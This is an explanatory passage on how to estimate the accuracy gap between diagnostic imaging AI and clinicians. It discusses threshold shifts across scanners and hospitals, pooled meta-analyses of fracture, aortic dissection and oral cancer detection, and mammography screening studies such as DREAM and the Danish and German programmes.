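Accuracy can fall at another hospital for two reasons. The software may rank sick patients above healthy ones less reliably, in which case its AUC falls and no choice of threshold will restore the old performance. Or all the scores may move up or down while the ranking stays as good as before, in which case the AUC stays the same but the old threshold gives a different sensitivity and specificity.

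The AI from the 200 invented images can illustrate a pure threshold problem. Suppose a second hospital has the same mix of patients but a newer scanner. If the scanner raises every score by the right amount, the middle threshold gives the results that the low threshold gave at the first hospital. If it lowers every score by the right amount, the middle threshold gives the results that the high one gave. The clinician's accuracy is 89% in every case.

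| Setting | AI sensitivity | AI specificity | AI accuracy | AI AUC | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 90% | 85% | 86% | 0.925 | +3 |
| Second hospital, scores higher | 95% | 75% | 79% | 0.925 | +10 |
| Second hospital, scores lower | 75% | 95% | 91% | 0.925 | −2 |
| Second hospital, threshold reset | 90% | 85% | 86% | 0.925 | +3 |

The gap ranges from −2 to +10 percentage points even though neither the clinician nor the software's ability to rank patients changes. When the scores drop, the AI's accuracy improves, but it misses 10 of the 40 diseased patients instead of 4.

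Something close to the second row happened in London. For *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), Kelly, Wilson and colleagues ran Google's mammography system at two NHS screening services in the winter of 2023–24, without affecting anyone's care. They had chosen its threshold using mammograms from about 2016. After two weeks, the system was flagging 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. It had flagged 6.5% on older mammograms from five services. Yet its AUC was 0.98 in both the old and the new data. The researchers attribute the increase in flagging to several changes between the two periods, including newer scanners. Even in the older data, the system had flagged 10.9% of women examined on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those examined on the previous model.

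Schurz and colleagues deliberately produced the same failure by setting each AI system's threshold on mammograms from Philips machines and applying it to mammograms from GE machines. Depending on the system, this cut the number of cancers found by 13% to 33% and the false alarm rate by 39% to 78%. Applying GE thresholds to Philips mammograms raised the number of cancers found by 11% to 33%, but it also raised one system's false alarm rate by 442%.

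In the Swedish data, a threshold that suited Philips images was too high for GE images. The direction was reversed in a Swiss screening programme, where Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial product on 22,673 mammograms (*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*). The median score, out of 100, was 3 on Philips machines, 8 on GE and 10 on Siemens, so a single threshold for all three was too high for Philips. The two studies tested different products, which suggests that a make of scanner has no fixed effect that a researcher could correct for.

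### Whether clinicians change between hospitals too

Radiologists' results also vary from place to place, even though radiologists don't diagnose pneumonia from the style of a left–right marker or use a numerical threshold that a new scanner could make unsuitable. As Soliman points out, thick CT slices hide small nodules from people as well as from software. Local practice also affects how many women are called back after a mammogram, and the share ranged from 3.2% to 4.9% across the five British services in the study of older mammograms. Readers change over time too, and those in London flagged fewer healthy women in 2023 than in the older data.

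The Swiss study allows a comparison of readers and software on each make of machine. All figures in the table are sensitivities. The human result is the combined decision of two radiologists and, if either saw something suspicious, a consensus meeting.

| Machine | Cancers | Radiologists | AI, one threshold for all machines | Gap | AI, threshold for this machine | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
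| Siemens | 74 | 83.8% | 90.5% | −6.7 | 87.8% | −4.0 |
| Philips | 35 | 94.3% | 65.7% | +28.6 | 77.1% | +17.2 |
| GE | 21 | 95.2% | 90.5% | +4.7 | 90.5% | +4.7 |

With one threshold, the gap was 35 points larger on Philips machines than on Siemens machines. About 25 of those points come from the AI and the other 10 from the radiologists. The radiologists' share could well be chance, since they missed only 12 cancers on Siemens machines and 2 on Philips. The short follow-up of one year also favours the radiologists. The AI had high sensitivity on Siemens and GE machines, but it flagged about 23% of healthy women there, against about 2% for the radiologists.

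A gap from an internal test therefore cannot stand in for an external one. Suppose that an AI has an accuracy of 90% in its developers' own test, where clinicians score 88%. At another hospital, the AI falls to 85% and clinicians to 87%. The gap has gone from −2 to +2, and the general rule is:

external gap = internal gap + fall in AI accuracy − fall in clinician accuracy

In this example, that is −2 + 5 − 1 = +2. Algorithms differ so much that the average falls in accuracy from the reviews can't replace the AI's actual fall, and studies rarely report the clinicians' fall.

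Another mistake is to add the external gap to the AI's internal accuracy. In the example, adding +2 to 90% gives a simulated expert with an accuracy of 92%, but the clinicians scored 88% at the first hospital and 87% at the second. This mistake is easy to make because a team that trains and tests on a single image collection often has only the internal figure.

### Checking software after installation

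Until recently, researchers rarely measured how software performed once a hospital had installed it. Only three of the 83 studies that Yu and colleagues reviewed collected any of their data prospectively, and none of the six in Suleman's review tested software in clinical use.

The London team set a first threshold on old data, watched the results for two weeks and then reset it. Missed cancers may take three years to come to light, so the team could not track sensitivity. They tracked the share of women flagged instead, and aimed to keep the AI within 2 percentage points of the first reader. The new threshold achieved this at one service, where the AI flagged 6.7% of women and the first reader 4.7%. At the other, the AI still flagged 10%, compared with 4.7% for the first reader.

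This kind of check catches threshold problems much better than ranking problems. If the software flags the right number of women but the wrong ones, the share flagged looks normal. Detecting that error requires confirmed cancers, and the trial produced only 73 among 9,266 women. The researchers estimate that measuring sensitivity to within 5 points requires 150 to 200 cancers found at screening, or about 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, and as many again for each patient group a hospital wants to check separately.

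Resetting a threshold also has limits. A 2026 benchmark of five model designs, *Cross-Sensor and Cross-Population Generalization of Deep Learning Models for Digital Mammography*, found that AUC fell by 0.2 to 0.3 when models moved to a new population. It describes recalibration on local images as "not optional", and one method it tested was temperature scaling, which rescales all the scores by a constant. That can make the scores match the actual risk of disease again, but it doesn't change the order of the patients, so it cannot recover the lost AUC. Blum and colleagues found a similar limit with Philips machines, where the AI missed 8 of 35 cancers even with a threshold specific to those machines. They suspect that the vendor had trained the AI on too few Philips images, and suggest that some programmes may have to stop using AI on certain machines.

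Even the thresholds in the Swiss study somewhat inflate the AI's accuracy, because the researchers had too few cancers to set some aside and chose the thresholds on the same mammograms they used for testing. Anyone who uses the performance gap from a study like this should check whether the AI ran at the vendor's threshold, one the hospital had reset on earlier patients, or one fitted to the test data.

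## Reading the gap in pooled reviews

A single external test covers one product, a few readers and the patients of one or two hospitals. Reviewers combine many such tests into a pooled estimate. The performance gap varies between pooled estimates, which makes it hard to choose one for a simulated expert, even though pooling seems to average out the quirks of each study. On sensitivity, the gap ranges from 16 percentage points in the AI's favour to 3 points in the clinicians' favour, and much of this variation comes from which studies and readers each pool includes.

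### How the pooling works

Reviewers begin with a two-by-two table for each study, which counts the diseased and healthy cases that a reader called correctly and incorrectly. Averaging the sensitivities and specificities separately would give a point below the curve, as it does for a group of readers. Suppose three hospitals test the invented AI on samples of the same size, each using a different one of its three thresholds. The separate averages are a sensitivity of 86.7% and a specificity of 85%, although the AI reaches 90% sensitivity at that specificity.

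A hierarchical meta-analysis reduces this problem by working on two levels. Within each study, it treats the counts as random draws around that study's true sensitivity and specificity, so a small study carries less weight than a large one. Across studies, it assumes that the true values vary around a common average. It estimates how widely they vary and how far a high sensitivity tends to go with a low specificity. The calculation uses log-odds instead of percentages:

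log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

Here p is the sensitivity or specificity as a fraction. This scale stretches the values near 100%, so no interval can extend past 100%. In the three-hospital example, averaging the log-odds and converting back gives 88.9% sensitivity and 87.3% specificity, a point much closer to the software's own curve.

The 95% confidence interval around the pooled result shows how precisely the reviewers know the average. It doesn't show the range of results to expect at the next hospital. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* (Husarek, Fuchss and colleagues, 2026) pooled 16 external tests of fracture-detection software for CT scans. The average sensitivity was 85%, with a confidence interval from 77% to 91%, but individual results ranged from 55% in a study of neck fractures to 99% in a study of rib fractures.

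A prediction region covers the values that a new study would probably have. A simplified version for sensitivity alone starts with the 16 published sensitivities, which have a mean of 1.74 and a standard deviation of 1.08 on the log-odds scale.

- Confidence interval for the average: 1.74 ± 1.96 × 1.08 ÷ √16, or 1.21 to 2.27, which converts to 77% to 91%.
- Prediction interval for a new study: 1.74 ± 1.96 × √(1.08² + 0.27²), or −0.43 to 3.91, which converts to about 39% to 98%.

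The 0.27 is the standard error of the average (1.08 ÷ √16). The calculation ignores chance variation within each study, which matters little here because most of the studies had more than 100 fractures. Adding studies would narrow the confidence interval but barely change the prediction interval, because hospitals, products and types of fracture really differ. In a full analysis, the prediction region is an oval around the average point on a plot of sensitivity against specificity. Anyone who uses a pooled figure for a particular simulation is making a prediction, so the prediction interval is the relevant range.

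### Two reviews that found no significant gap

*A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals in detecting diseases* (2019), by Liu and colleagues, reviews 82 studies, and Kachmar and colleagues point out that few of them made fair comparisons. Only 25 had an external test. In the 14 that also tested the AI and health professionals on the same sample, pooled sensitivity was 87.0% for the AI and 86.4% for the health professionals, and pooled specificity was 92.5% for the AI and 90.5% for the health professionals. The performance gap is therefore −0.6 points on sensitivity and −2.0 on specificity.

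These gaps are small enough that how the reviewers chose results matters. When a study reported several two-by-two tables, they kept the one with the highest accuracy, and part of a top score is luck. If a team tests three versions of its software on 200 images, and all three are truly 86% accurate, the best score will be about 2 points too high on average, or somewhat less if the versions make similar errors. Clinicians' scores are inflated in the same way when a study reports each reader separately. The net effect on the gap depends on whether the software or the clinicians had more results to choose from.

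The review also covers every disease that doctors diagnose from images, so its average mixes very different tasks. Its search ended in June 2019, so all the software in it is now more than seven years old.

In 2022 Rachel Kuo and colleagues at Oxford published a narrower review of 42 studies on detecting fractures, 37 of them on X-rays and five on CT. In internal tests, the AI had a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 91%, and clinicians had 91% and 92%. In external tests, the AI had 91% on both measures and clinicians had 94% on both. Clinicians' 3-point lead in external tests is the same size as the 3% that the FairHAI benchmark builds into its simulated clinicians. None of the differences between clinicians and AI was statistically significant. Hall (2022) reported in *Fracture Detection* that 22 of the 42 studies had a high risk of bias.

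The gap in sensitivity (clinicians minus AI) moved from −1 to +3 points mainly because the clinicians did better in the external tests. Their sensitivity was 3 points higher, while the AI's was only 1 point lower. On specificity, the clinicians gained 2 points and the AI did not change. An AI developed at another hospital gives radiologists no reason to read better, so the likelier explanation is that the external studies used different readers or easier images.

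The make-up of the pools supports that explanation. Morton reports in *AI comparable to clinicians for diagnosing fractures* that 36 of the 42 studies developed and internally tested an algorithm, and only nine of those also tested it externally. Only 24 of the 42 compared AI with clinicians. Of these, 16 used experts, seven used both experts and non-experts, and one used non-experts alone. The other 18 could contribute only to the AI's average. The +3 is therefore a difference between averages from two partly different sets of studies, and some of it may reflect harder images in the studies that tested AI alone.

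In all but one study, clinicians got no background information about the patient, a flaw that probably had the opposite effect and lowered their results. In an editorial on the review, Jérémie Cohen and Matthew McInnes argued that a fair comparison has to reflect typical clinical practice.

### How uncertain the fracture gap is

The abstract of Kuo's review gives a confidence interval for each side but none for the gap between them. A rough one for external sensitivity can still be worked out. The AI's interval runs from 84% to 95%, so half its width is 5.5 points. The clinicians' runs from 90% to 96%, so half its width is 3 points. When two estimates are independent, their uncertainties combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

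√(5.5² + 3²) ≈ 6.3

The gap is then 3 ± 6.3 points, or from about −3 to +9. The same steps for specificity give about −4 to +10.

This calculation assumes symmetrical errors, but the AI's interval reaches 7 points below its average and 4 above. Allowing for that moves the range for sensitivity to about −3 to +10. The calculation also assumes that the two pools are independent. If some studies contributed to both pools, hard images would have lowered both averages together, and the true interval for the gap would be narrower. Rounding adds at most one more point of error. The interval applies only to the average gap across studies, so the gap at a new hospital could easily fall outside it.

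The interval includes zero, so the difference is not significant, but it also includes +9. For an AI with a sensitivity of 91%, the data are compatible with a clinician who finds 88% of fractures and with one who finds all of them. The lack of significance means only that the studies were not precise enough to distinguish between these possibilities.

Showing that two readers are equal takes a different kind of test. Researchers have to choose in advance the largest difference that would not matter, such as 3 points, and then show that the whole interval lies between −3 and +3. The interval here is more than 12 points wide, so it would not fit in that range even if the observed gap were zero. Halving its width would take roughly four times as many comparable studies. Morton quotes Kuo's team as cautiously suggesting that AI is "noninferior" to clinicians, but the evidence for that is weak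 because the interval includes the possibility that AI misses 9 more fractures in every 100. Liu and colleagues went further and called the two equivalent, although the same rough method gives their sensitivity gap an interval from about −7 to +6.

Lex, Di Michele and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence for Hip Fracture Detection and Outcome Prediction*, also described the error rates of AI and clinicians as similar. They pooled eight studies that tested AI and staff-level clinicians on the same hip X-rays. The AI's odds of error were 0.79 times the clinicians' odds, with an interval from 0.48 to 1.31. If the clinicians are 90% accurate, the AI is about 92% accurate, but the data fit anything from 87% to 95%, which is 3 points below the clinicians to 5 points above.

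### Later reviews of fractures

More recent reviews of fracture detection mostly find that AI is more sensitive than clinicians. The largest gap comes from *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products* (Husarek, Hess and colleagues, 2024), which covers 17 studies and 38,978 X-rays. Seven of the studies tested the software alone, clinicians alone and clinicians using the software. In those seven, the AI had a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 91%, compared with 67% and 96% for unaided clinicians. The gap, clinicians minus AI, is −16 points on sensitivity and +5 on specificity, and both differences were significant.

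This comparison is sounder than Kuo's because both figures come from the same seven studies. Across all 15 studies in the review that tested the software alone, its sensitivity was 91%. Comparing that with the clinicians' 67%, which came from only seven studies, would have given a misleading gap of −24 percentage points.

Averages like these hide large differences between body parts. The software's sensitivity was only 66% for rib fractures, and its specificity was only 63% for the spine. In industry-funded studies, sensitivity was 94% and specificity 86%, compared with 89% and 90% in the others. This may reflect a lower threshold as much as better software, but a 5-point shift in sensitivity is as large as many of the gaps that people want to use to simulate experts.

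The choice of reference standard also changes the scores. Most of the studies used experts' readings of the same X-rays as the reference, but the two in which the software did worst used CT. In one of them, the software's sensitivity was 42%. CT reveals fractures that are barely visible on an X-ray, so using it as the reference lowers the measured sensitivity of both clinicians and software. Clinicians also had considerable difficulty with rib fractures.

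The review of CT scans by Husarek, Fuchss and colleagues gives a smaller gap, but its sign for sensitivity depends on which AI figure is subtracted. Unaided clinicians had a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 93% across seven studies, while AI alone had 89% and 92% across 29. The gap, clinicians minus AI, is therefore −6 percentage points for sensitivity and +1 for specificity. The AI sensitivity combines internal tests (94%) with external ones (85%), and using only the external tests shrinks the gap to −2 points. Commercial products had a pooled sensitivity of 77%, which would change the gap to +6. All three comparisons use the same clinician sensitivity, which has an interval of 71% to 91%.

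The AI's 9-point drop between internal and external tests is also much larger than the 1-point drop in Kuo's review. Neither figure comes from testing the same software at one hospital and then another, so both depend partly on which teams chose to run an external test. Those tests remain uncommon. Of the 40 studies in *Deep learning and hybrid architectures for atypical and complex bone fracture diagnosis*, only 11 had one, and only one study tested its software prospectively.

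In children, the gap is in the same direction but smaller. Calleja, Muscat and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Paediatric and Adolescent Fracture Detection*, found that AI was 4 percentage points more sensitive than human readers (interval 2 to 7), with no difference in specificity (−5 to +5). They subtracted the readers' result from the AI's within each of five studies and then averaged the differences. This compares AI and readers within each study's patients, but unlike a hierarchical model, it treats sensitivity and specificity as unrelated. Some of the studies in the review also shared authors and patients, and counting the same children twice makes an interval too narrow.

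One study in that review, by Gasmi and colleagues, shows how much readers can differ within an average. On X-rays of 878 children, the AI had a sensitivity of 95.7% and a specificity of 91.6%. Paediatric radiologists did better on both measures, with 98.4% and 99.7%, while emergency physicians had 81.9% and 95.0%. The sensitivity gap (clinicians minus AI) on the same images was therefore +2.7 percentage points for the radiologists and −13.8 for the emergency physicians, with junior and senior trainees in between.

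The pattern is the same for hip fractures in adults. *Artificial Intelligence‐Guided Assessment of Femoral Neck Fractures in Radiographs* collects sensitivities of 69% for general practitioners, 73% for orthopaedic trainees, 77% for radiology trainees and 96% for chief residents in orthopaedics. Lex and colleagues report an average sensitivity of 89% for AI. Measured against that average, the gap would be −20 percentage points for the general practitioners and +7 for the chief residents, although the AI and the clinicians read different images.

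Differences in readers probably explain much of the disagreement between the fracture reviews. In *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) pooled 17 studies of whether software helps doctors. The doctors' sensitivity was 73% without help and 87% with it, while their specificity was 94% and 95%. The reviewers excluded studies without human readers, and they did not pool the results of the software alone, so their review contains no gap between clinicians and AI. But the unaided doctors' sensitivity was 21 percentage points lower than that of the clinicians in Kuo's external pool, at the same specificity.

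Part of that difference may come from the design of studies about assistance. They often recruit junior doctors, who have the most to gain. In this review, the software raised juniors' sensitivity by 21 points and seniors' by 10. Many of the studies also used test sets in which half the patients had fractures. More than half of the 28 included studies checked diagnoses against CT, MRI or later follow-up, which exposes more missed fractures than a second look at the X-ray.

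The larger pools of AI results agree more closely. Nowroozi, Salehi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 100 studies of plain X-rays. In the 83 that gave full counts, algorithms had a pooled sensitivity of 91% and specificity of 92%. Both figures were 91% in Kuo's external tests, and they were 91% and 89% in the 15 studies of commercial products.

Some reviews lack the data needed to calculate a performance gap. *Artificial intelligence in fracture detection with different image modalities and data types* (Jung, Dai and colleagues, 2024) pooled only the performance of AI. *Convolutional neural networks in paediatric fracture detection* (Pervez, Hasan and Norrish, 2026) used human readers as the reference standard, so the AI could match them but never beat them. Subtracting the AI's sensitivity from 100% would give the rate at which it missed fractures those readers had identified, not a performance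 gap.

### Aortic dissection and oral cancer

Outside fractures, AI's clearest lead is in aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of image-based deep learning models for aortic dissection segmentation and diagnosis*, found four studies that compared AI with a total of 13 clinicians. The clinicians had a pooled sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 92%. In external tests from the same four studies, AI had a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 89%. The gap, clinicians minus AI, is −14 percentage points on sensitivity and +3 on specificity.

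The review's abstract gives the clinicians' specificity as 95%, with an interval from 88% to 94%. An average cannot lie outside its own interval, so the main text is a better source for this figure.

The rough method used for Kuo's figures gives a sensitivity gap between −27 and −1, so the AI's lead is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The interval for the clinicians' AUC ran from 0.18 to 1.00, which rules out almost nothing. The images may also have put the clinicians at a disadvantage. One of the four studies used CT scans without contrast dye, whereas doctors normally confirm a dissection with CT angiography, which uses dye to show the blood flow. Clinicians who would have ordered another scan in practice had to answer from the one they were given.

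The reviewers rated 18 of their 20 diagnostic studies at low risk of bias, although all 20 had a case-control design, in which researchers select patients already known to have or not have the disease. They reasoned that a machine's rules do not change with the type of study. That is true, but the design also affects how obvious the cases are, and therefore how well both the AI and the clinicians perform.

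Oral cancer is the only one of these topics in which reviewers accepted only direct comparisons. Nieri, Serni and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosis of Oral Cancer With Deep Learning*, excluded any study that had not tested both AI and human diagnosis, because differences between study populations can distort indirect comparisons. They found three studies suitable for pooling that compared AI with experts on photographs of the mouth, and two that compared it with medical students. They used a Bayesian version of the hierarchical model, whose 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability, given the model and its starting assumptions.

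Against experts, the gap was −2.4 on sensitivity (−20.6 to +9.3) and +4.1 on specificity (−3.8 to +21.8). Against students, it was −10.8 on sensitivity (−32.4 to +3.8) and −1.0 on specificity (−11.1 to +11.9). The reviewers concluded that AI was comparable to experts and outperformed students on sensitivity, but all four intervals include zero, so neither conclusion is secure. The reviewers also rated the evidence as low-certainty, and none of the studies had a low risk of bias.

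The three studies behind the −2.4 do not resemble one another:

- Fu and colleagues compared an algorithm with seven specialists, who were 0.7 points more sensitive.
- Dinesh and colleagues compared another with two specialists on 60 images, and the specialists were 5 points more sensitive and 20 points more specific.
- Ye and colleagues found that their most senior readers were 19 points less sensitive than the AI and 6 points more specific.

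An average of −2.4 therefore describes none of them well. Fu's and Dinesh's teams counted precancerous changes together with cancer, while Ye's kept them apart, so the readers were answering different questions. All the clinicians worked from photographs, although in practice they would also feel the lesion and ask about the patient's habits.

### The pooled gaps side by side

As before, a positive gap in the table favours the clinicians. The last two columns convert the gaps into accuracy for two mixes of patients. A dash means the review does not provide both sides of the comparison.

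| Review | Source of the two pools | Sensitivity gap | Specificity gap | Accuracy gap, half diseased | Accuracy gap, one in ten diseased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, any disease | Same 14 studies | −0.6 | −2.0 | −1.3 | −1.9 |
| Kuo and colleagues, fractures, internal tests | Partly different studies | −1 | +1 | 0 | +0.8 |
| Kuo and colleagues, fractures, external tests | Partly different studies | +3 | +3 | +3 | +3 |
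| Husarek, Hess and colleagues, commercial fracture products | Same 7 studies | −16 | +5 | −5.5 | +2.9 |
| Husarek, Fuchss and colleagues, fractures on CT, all AI tests | 7 studies of clinicians, 29 of AI | −6 | +1 | −2.5 | +0.3 |
| Husarek, Fuchss and colleagues, fractures on CT, external AI tests | 7 studies of clinicians, 16 of AI | −2 | +1 | −0.5 | +0.7 |
| Calleja and colleagues, fractures in children | Same 5 studies | −4 | 0 | −2 | −0.4 |
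| Zhao and colleagues, aortic dissection | Same 4 studies | −14 | +3 | −5.5 | +1.3 |
| Nieri and colleagues, oral cancer, experts | Same 3 studies | −2.4 | +4.1 | +0.9 | +3.5 |
| Nieri and colleagues, oral cancer, students | Same 2 studies | −10.8 | −1.0 | −5.9 | −2.0 |
| Zhang, Tang and colleagues, fractures | Clinicians only | – | – | – | – |
| Jung and colleagues, fractures | AI only | – | – | – | – |
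| Pervez and colleagues, fractures in children | AI only | – | – | – | – |

The specificity gaps range from −2 to +5, while the sensitivity gaps range from −16 to +3. In most of these reviews, clinicians were slightly better than AI at correctly identifying healthy patients. The share of diseased patients they detected depended heavily on their training, the images and the reference standard.

In four of the rows, the accuracy gap changes sign between the two mixes of patients. With the commercial fracture products, the AI is 5.5 points more accurate when half the patients have a fracture, and the clinicians are 2.9 points more accurate when one in ten does. If a simulated expert is specified by accuracy alone, the same seven studies could justify making it better or worse than the AI.

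Clinicians lead on both measures only in the row for Kuo's external tests. In that row, as in some others, the two averages come from partly different studies. In the fracture reviews that drew both averages from the same studies, clinicians were less sensitive than the AI, by 4 points in children and by 16 points when the AI was a commercial product.

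## Finding the gap in breast imaging

Screening mammography, in which healthy women have regular breast X-rays to find cancer early, gives the most informative comparisons between clinicians and AI. Screening programmes invite every woman in an age group, so their archives hold the ordinary mix of patients, of whom only one or two in a hundred have cancer. The archives also record each radiologist's decision, made before anyone knew the outcome. In countries with a cancer registry, researchers can look up which women later developed breast cancer, including those the radiologists had cleared.

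Breast imaging studies are also much larger than most others in medical imaging. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system* (Hovda, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tested a commercial product on just over a million Norwegian examinations. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) compared another product with 1,258 trained readers from the British screening programme.

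In the US, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. Many European programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists each judge the mammogram and a third radiologist or a meeting settles disagreements. A European study can therefore compare AI with the first reader, the second reader or their combined decision, and the performance gap depends on which it uses.

### The DREAM challenge

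The DREAM challenge was an open competition in 2016 and 2017 to build software that finds breast cancer on mammograms. Schaffter, Buist and colleagues (2020) report in *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms* that the organisers kept the images behind a firewall. Teams sent in their software and the organisers trained and tested it, so nobody could tune a model on the final test images. Of the 126 teams, 31 submitted a final entry.

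The training images came from Kaiser Permanente Washington, an American health system, which also supplied the images for one of the final tests. The other test, the only external validation, used 166,578 examinations from Stockholm that were not used in training. In both datasets, 1.1% of the women were diagnosed with cancer within 12 months.

The radiologists had answered only yes or no, so the organisers set each algorithm's threshold to match the radiologists' sensitivity and then compared specificity. They also combined eight of the leading algorithms into one.

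| Radiologists | Their sensitivity | Their specificity | Best algorithm's specificity | Gap | Combined algorithms' specificity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, one reader | 85.9% | 90.5% | 66.3% | +24.2 | 76.1% | +14.4 |
| Sweden, first reader | 77.1% | 96.7% | 88.0% | +8.7 | 92.5% | +4.2 |
| Sweden, consensus | 83.9% | 98.5% | 81.2% | +17.3 | – | – |

In Sweden, the specificity gap between the readers and the best algorithm doubled when the comparator changed from the first reader to the consensus, although the software and the women were the same. The consensus had a specificity 1.8 points higher than the first reader's. It also had a higher sensitivity, and to match it the algorithm needed a lower threshold, which lowered its specificity by 6.8 points.

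The gap between the software and a single reader was almost three times as large in the US as in Sweden. Software usually does worse on outside data, so a larger gap in Sweden would have been less surprising. Schaffter and colleagues suggest two reasons. The American radiologists worked at a higher sensitivity, which left the software less room to avoid false alarms. Swedish women also went longer between screenings, which may have made their cancers easier to see. The second reason fits the best algorithm's AUC, which was 0.858 on the American images and 0.903 on the Swedish ones.

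### Google's system and two reviews

*International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney, Godbole and colleagues, 2020) reported the opposite result for Google's system. On British mammograms, the system was 2.7 percentage points more sensitive than the first reader and 1.2 points more specific. On mammograms from one American centre, it beat the radiologists by 9.4 points on sensitivity and 5.7 on specificity. The team had trained that version on images from both countries. To see whether the system would work in a new country, they trained another version on British images alone and tested it on the same American women's mammograms. It still beat the radiologists, by 8.1 points on sensitivity and 3.5 on specificity, so the external performance gap was −8.1 and −3.5 points respectively.

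The American sample had only 3,097 women, 22% of whom had cancer, and more than 99% of the mammograms came from one family of machines. The researchers also counted cancers that appeared up to 27 months after the mammogram, compared with 12 months in the DREAM challenge, and a longer follow-up lowers the radiologists' measured sensitivity. These factors make it hard to say how much of the difference in results between the two studies came from better software.

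Two reviews of external tests seem to contradict each other. Freeman, Geppert and colleagues (2021), in *Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes*, found three studies that compared AI with the radiologists' original decisions on 79,910 women. Of the 36 AI systems, 34 were less accurate than a single radiologist, and all were less accurate than a consensus of radiologists. Anderson, Marinovich and colleagues, in *Independent External Validation of Artificial Intelligence Algorithms for Automated Interpretation*, found five studies that compared AI alone with radiologists. In three of them, the AI had the higher AUC, by 0.02 to 0.13.

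Freeman's team counted 36 systems, of which 32 came from the DREAM challenge, three from a Swedish study of commercial products and one from Google. The figure of 34 out of 36 therefore mostly reflects the entries to one competition in 2017. Anderson's team counted studies instead of systems, and eight of the 13 in their review were at least partly reader studies, which can understate how well radiologists perform at work. Freeman's team kept such studies separate. They found five, with 1,086 women in total, almost half of whom had cancer. The results favoured the AI in all five, but only two tested it alone. In the other three, radiologists used it as an aid.

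Neither count is a good basis for choosing a gap today. The studies are old, and only two of Anderson's 13 took their outcomes from a cancer registry.

### AI alone in the German programme

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, reported internal and external results for one AI model and for the radiologists at the same sites. They trained the model on mammograms from six German screening sites, then tested it on other women from those sites and on women from two new sites. Before testing, they used tuning data to set the threshold where the AI matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 86%. The radiologists' figures are the average of the two readers' separate decisions, before any consensus meeting. Vara, which makes the software, paid for the study.

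| Test | Radiologist sensitivity | AI sensitivity | Gap | Radiologist specificity | AI specificity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal, six sites | 85.7% | 84.2% | +1.5 | 93.4% | 89.5% | +3.9 |
| External, two new sites | 87.2% | 84.6% | +2.6 | 93.4% | 91.3% | +2.1 |

At the new sites, the AI improved on both sensitivity and specificity, while the radiologists improved only on sensitivity. The gap in sensitivity grew because the radiologists found more of the cancers and the AI did only slightly better. The gap in specificity shrank because the AI raised fewer false alarms and the radiologists' rate stayed the same.

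The new sites belonged to the same national programme and had the same rules and makes of machine, so this was a fairly easy external test. The study also included only cancers that the screening programme had found, so the AI could not get credit for finding a cancer that both readers had missed.

Leibig's team also tested a form of deferral in which the AI decided the cases it was confident about and left the rest to a radiologist. On the external data, this gave a sensitivity of 89.8% and a specificity of 94.3%, better than the radiologists or the AI alone, and the AI correctly cleared 63% of the examinations without a radiologist. Because the archive held two real decisions for every mammogram, the team did not need to simulate an expert.

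### One reader, two readers or a combined decision

*Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* (Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues, 2023) tested a commercial AI product on almost every screening mammogram from one Danish region over four years. The data cover 249,402 examinations and 2,033 cancers, which were traced through national registries for up to two years after each screening. The study set the AI's threshold on the same data to match the first reader's specificity, which gave the AI a sensitivity of 62.6% and a specificity of 97.7%.

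| Danish comparator | Sensitivity | Specificity | Sensitivity gap | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reader | 63.5% | 97.7% | +0.9 | 0.0 |
| Second reader | 67.8% | 98.0% | +5.2 | +0.3 |
| Combined decision | 74.0% | 97.8% | +11.4 | +0.1 |

The AI was about as good as the first reader and clearly worse than the two readers together. Experience probably explains much of the difference between the first and second readers. Radiologists with less than five years in screening did 56.5% of the first readings, while those with ten years or more did 68% of the second readings.

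Accuracy shows almost none of this because more than 99% of the women were healthy. The accuracy gap is about 0 for the first reader, 0.3 for the second and 0.2 for the combined decision. A researcher who simulated experts using accuracy alone would make the pair of readers slightly worse than the second reader, even though the pair found 6 more of every 100 cancers.

With its threshold set to match the first reader's sensitivity, the AI found 1,292 cancers and the first reader found 1,291, but they disagreed on 23% of all the cancers. By these figures, both missed about a quarter of the cancers, compared with about 13% if their errors had been independent. The AI and the first reader therefore tended to miss the same cancers, but each also caught more than 200 that the other missed.

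### Which cancers count

In a screening study, some groups of cancers favour clinicians and others favour AI. Screen-detected cancers are found at the screening itself, while interval cancers come to light between screenings, usually because the woman notices a symptom. Two studies, Kühl's and *Comparing Prognostic Factors of Cancers Identified by Artificial Intelligence* (2023), make it possible to calculate the sensitivity gap for each group. The second covers 194,145 British examinations.

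| Cancers | Danish first reader | Danish AI | Gap | British first reader | British AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected | 84.9% | 78.4% | +6.5 | 90.8% | 85.9% | +4.9 |
| Interval | 7.0% | 21.0% | −14.0 | 7.2% | 31.7% | −24.5 |
| Both groups | 63.5% | 62.6% | +0.9 | 78.6% | 78.0% | +0.6 |

The pattern follows from how the two groups are defined. At least one radiologist must have flagged each screen-detected cancer, so radiologists score well on that group. Interval cancers are mostly ones that radiologists cleared. The first reader is credited with detecting one only if they flagged the woman and a colleague then overruled them or further tests found nothing. The AI did not affect which group a cancer fell into.

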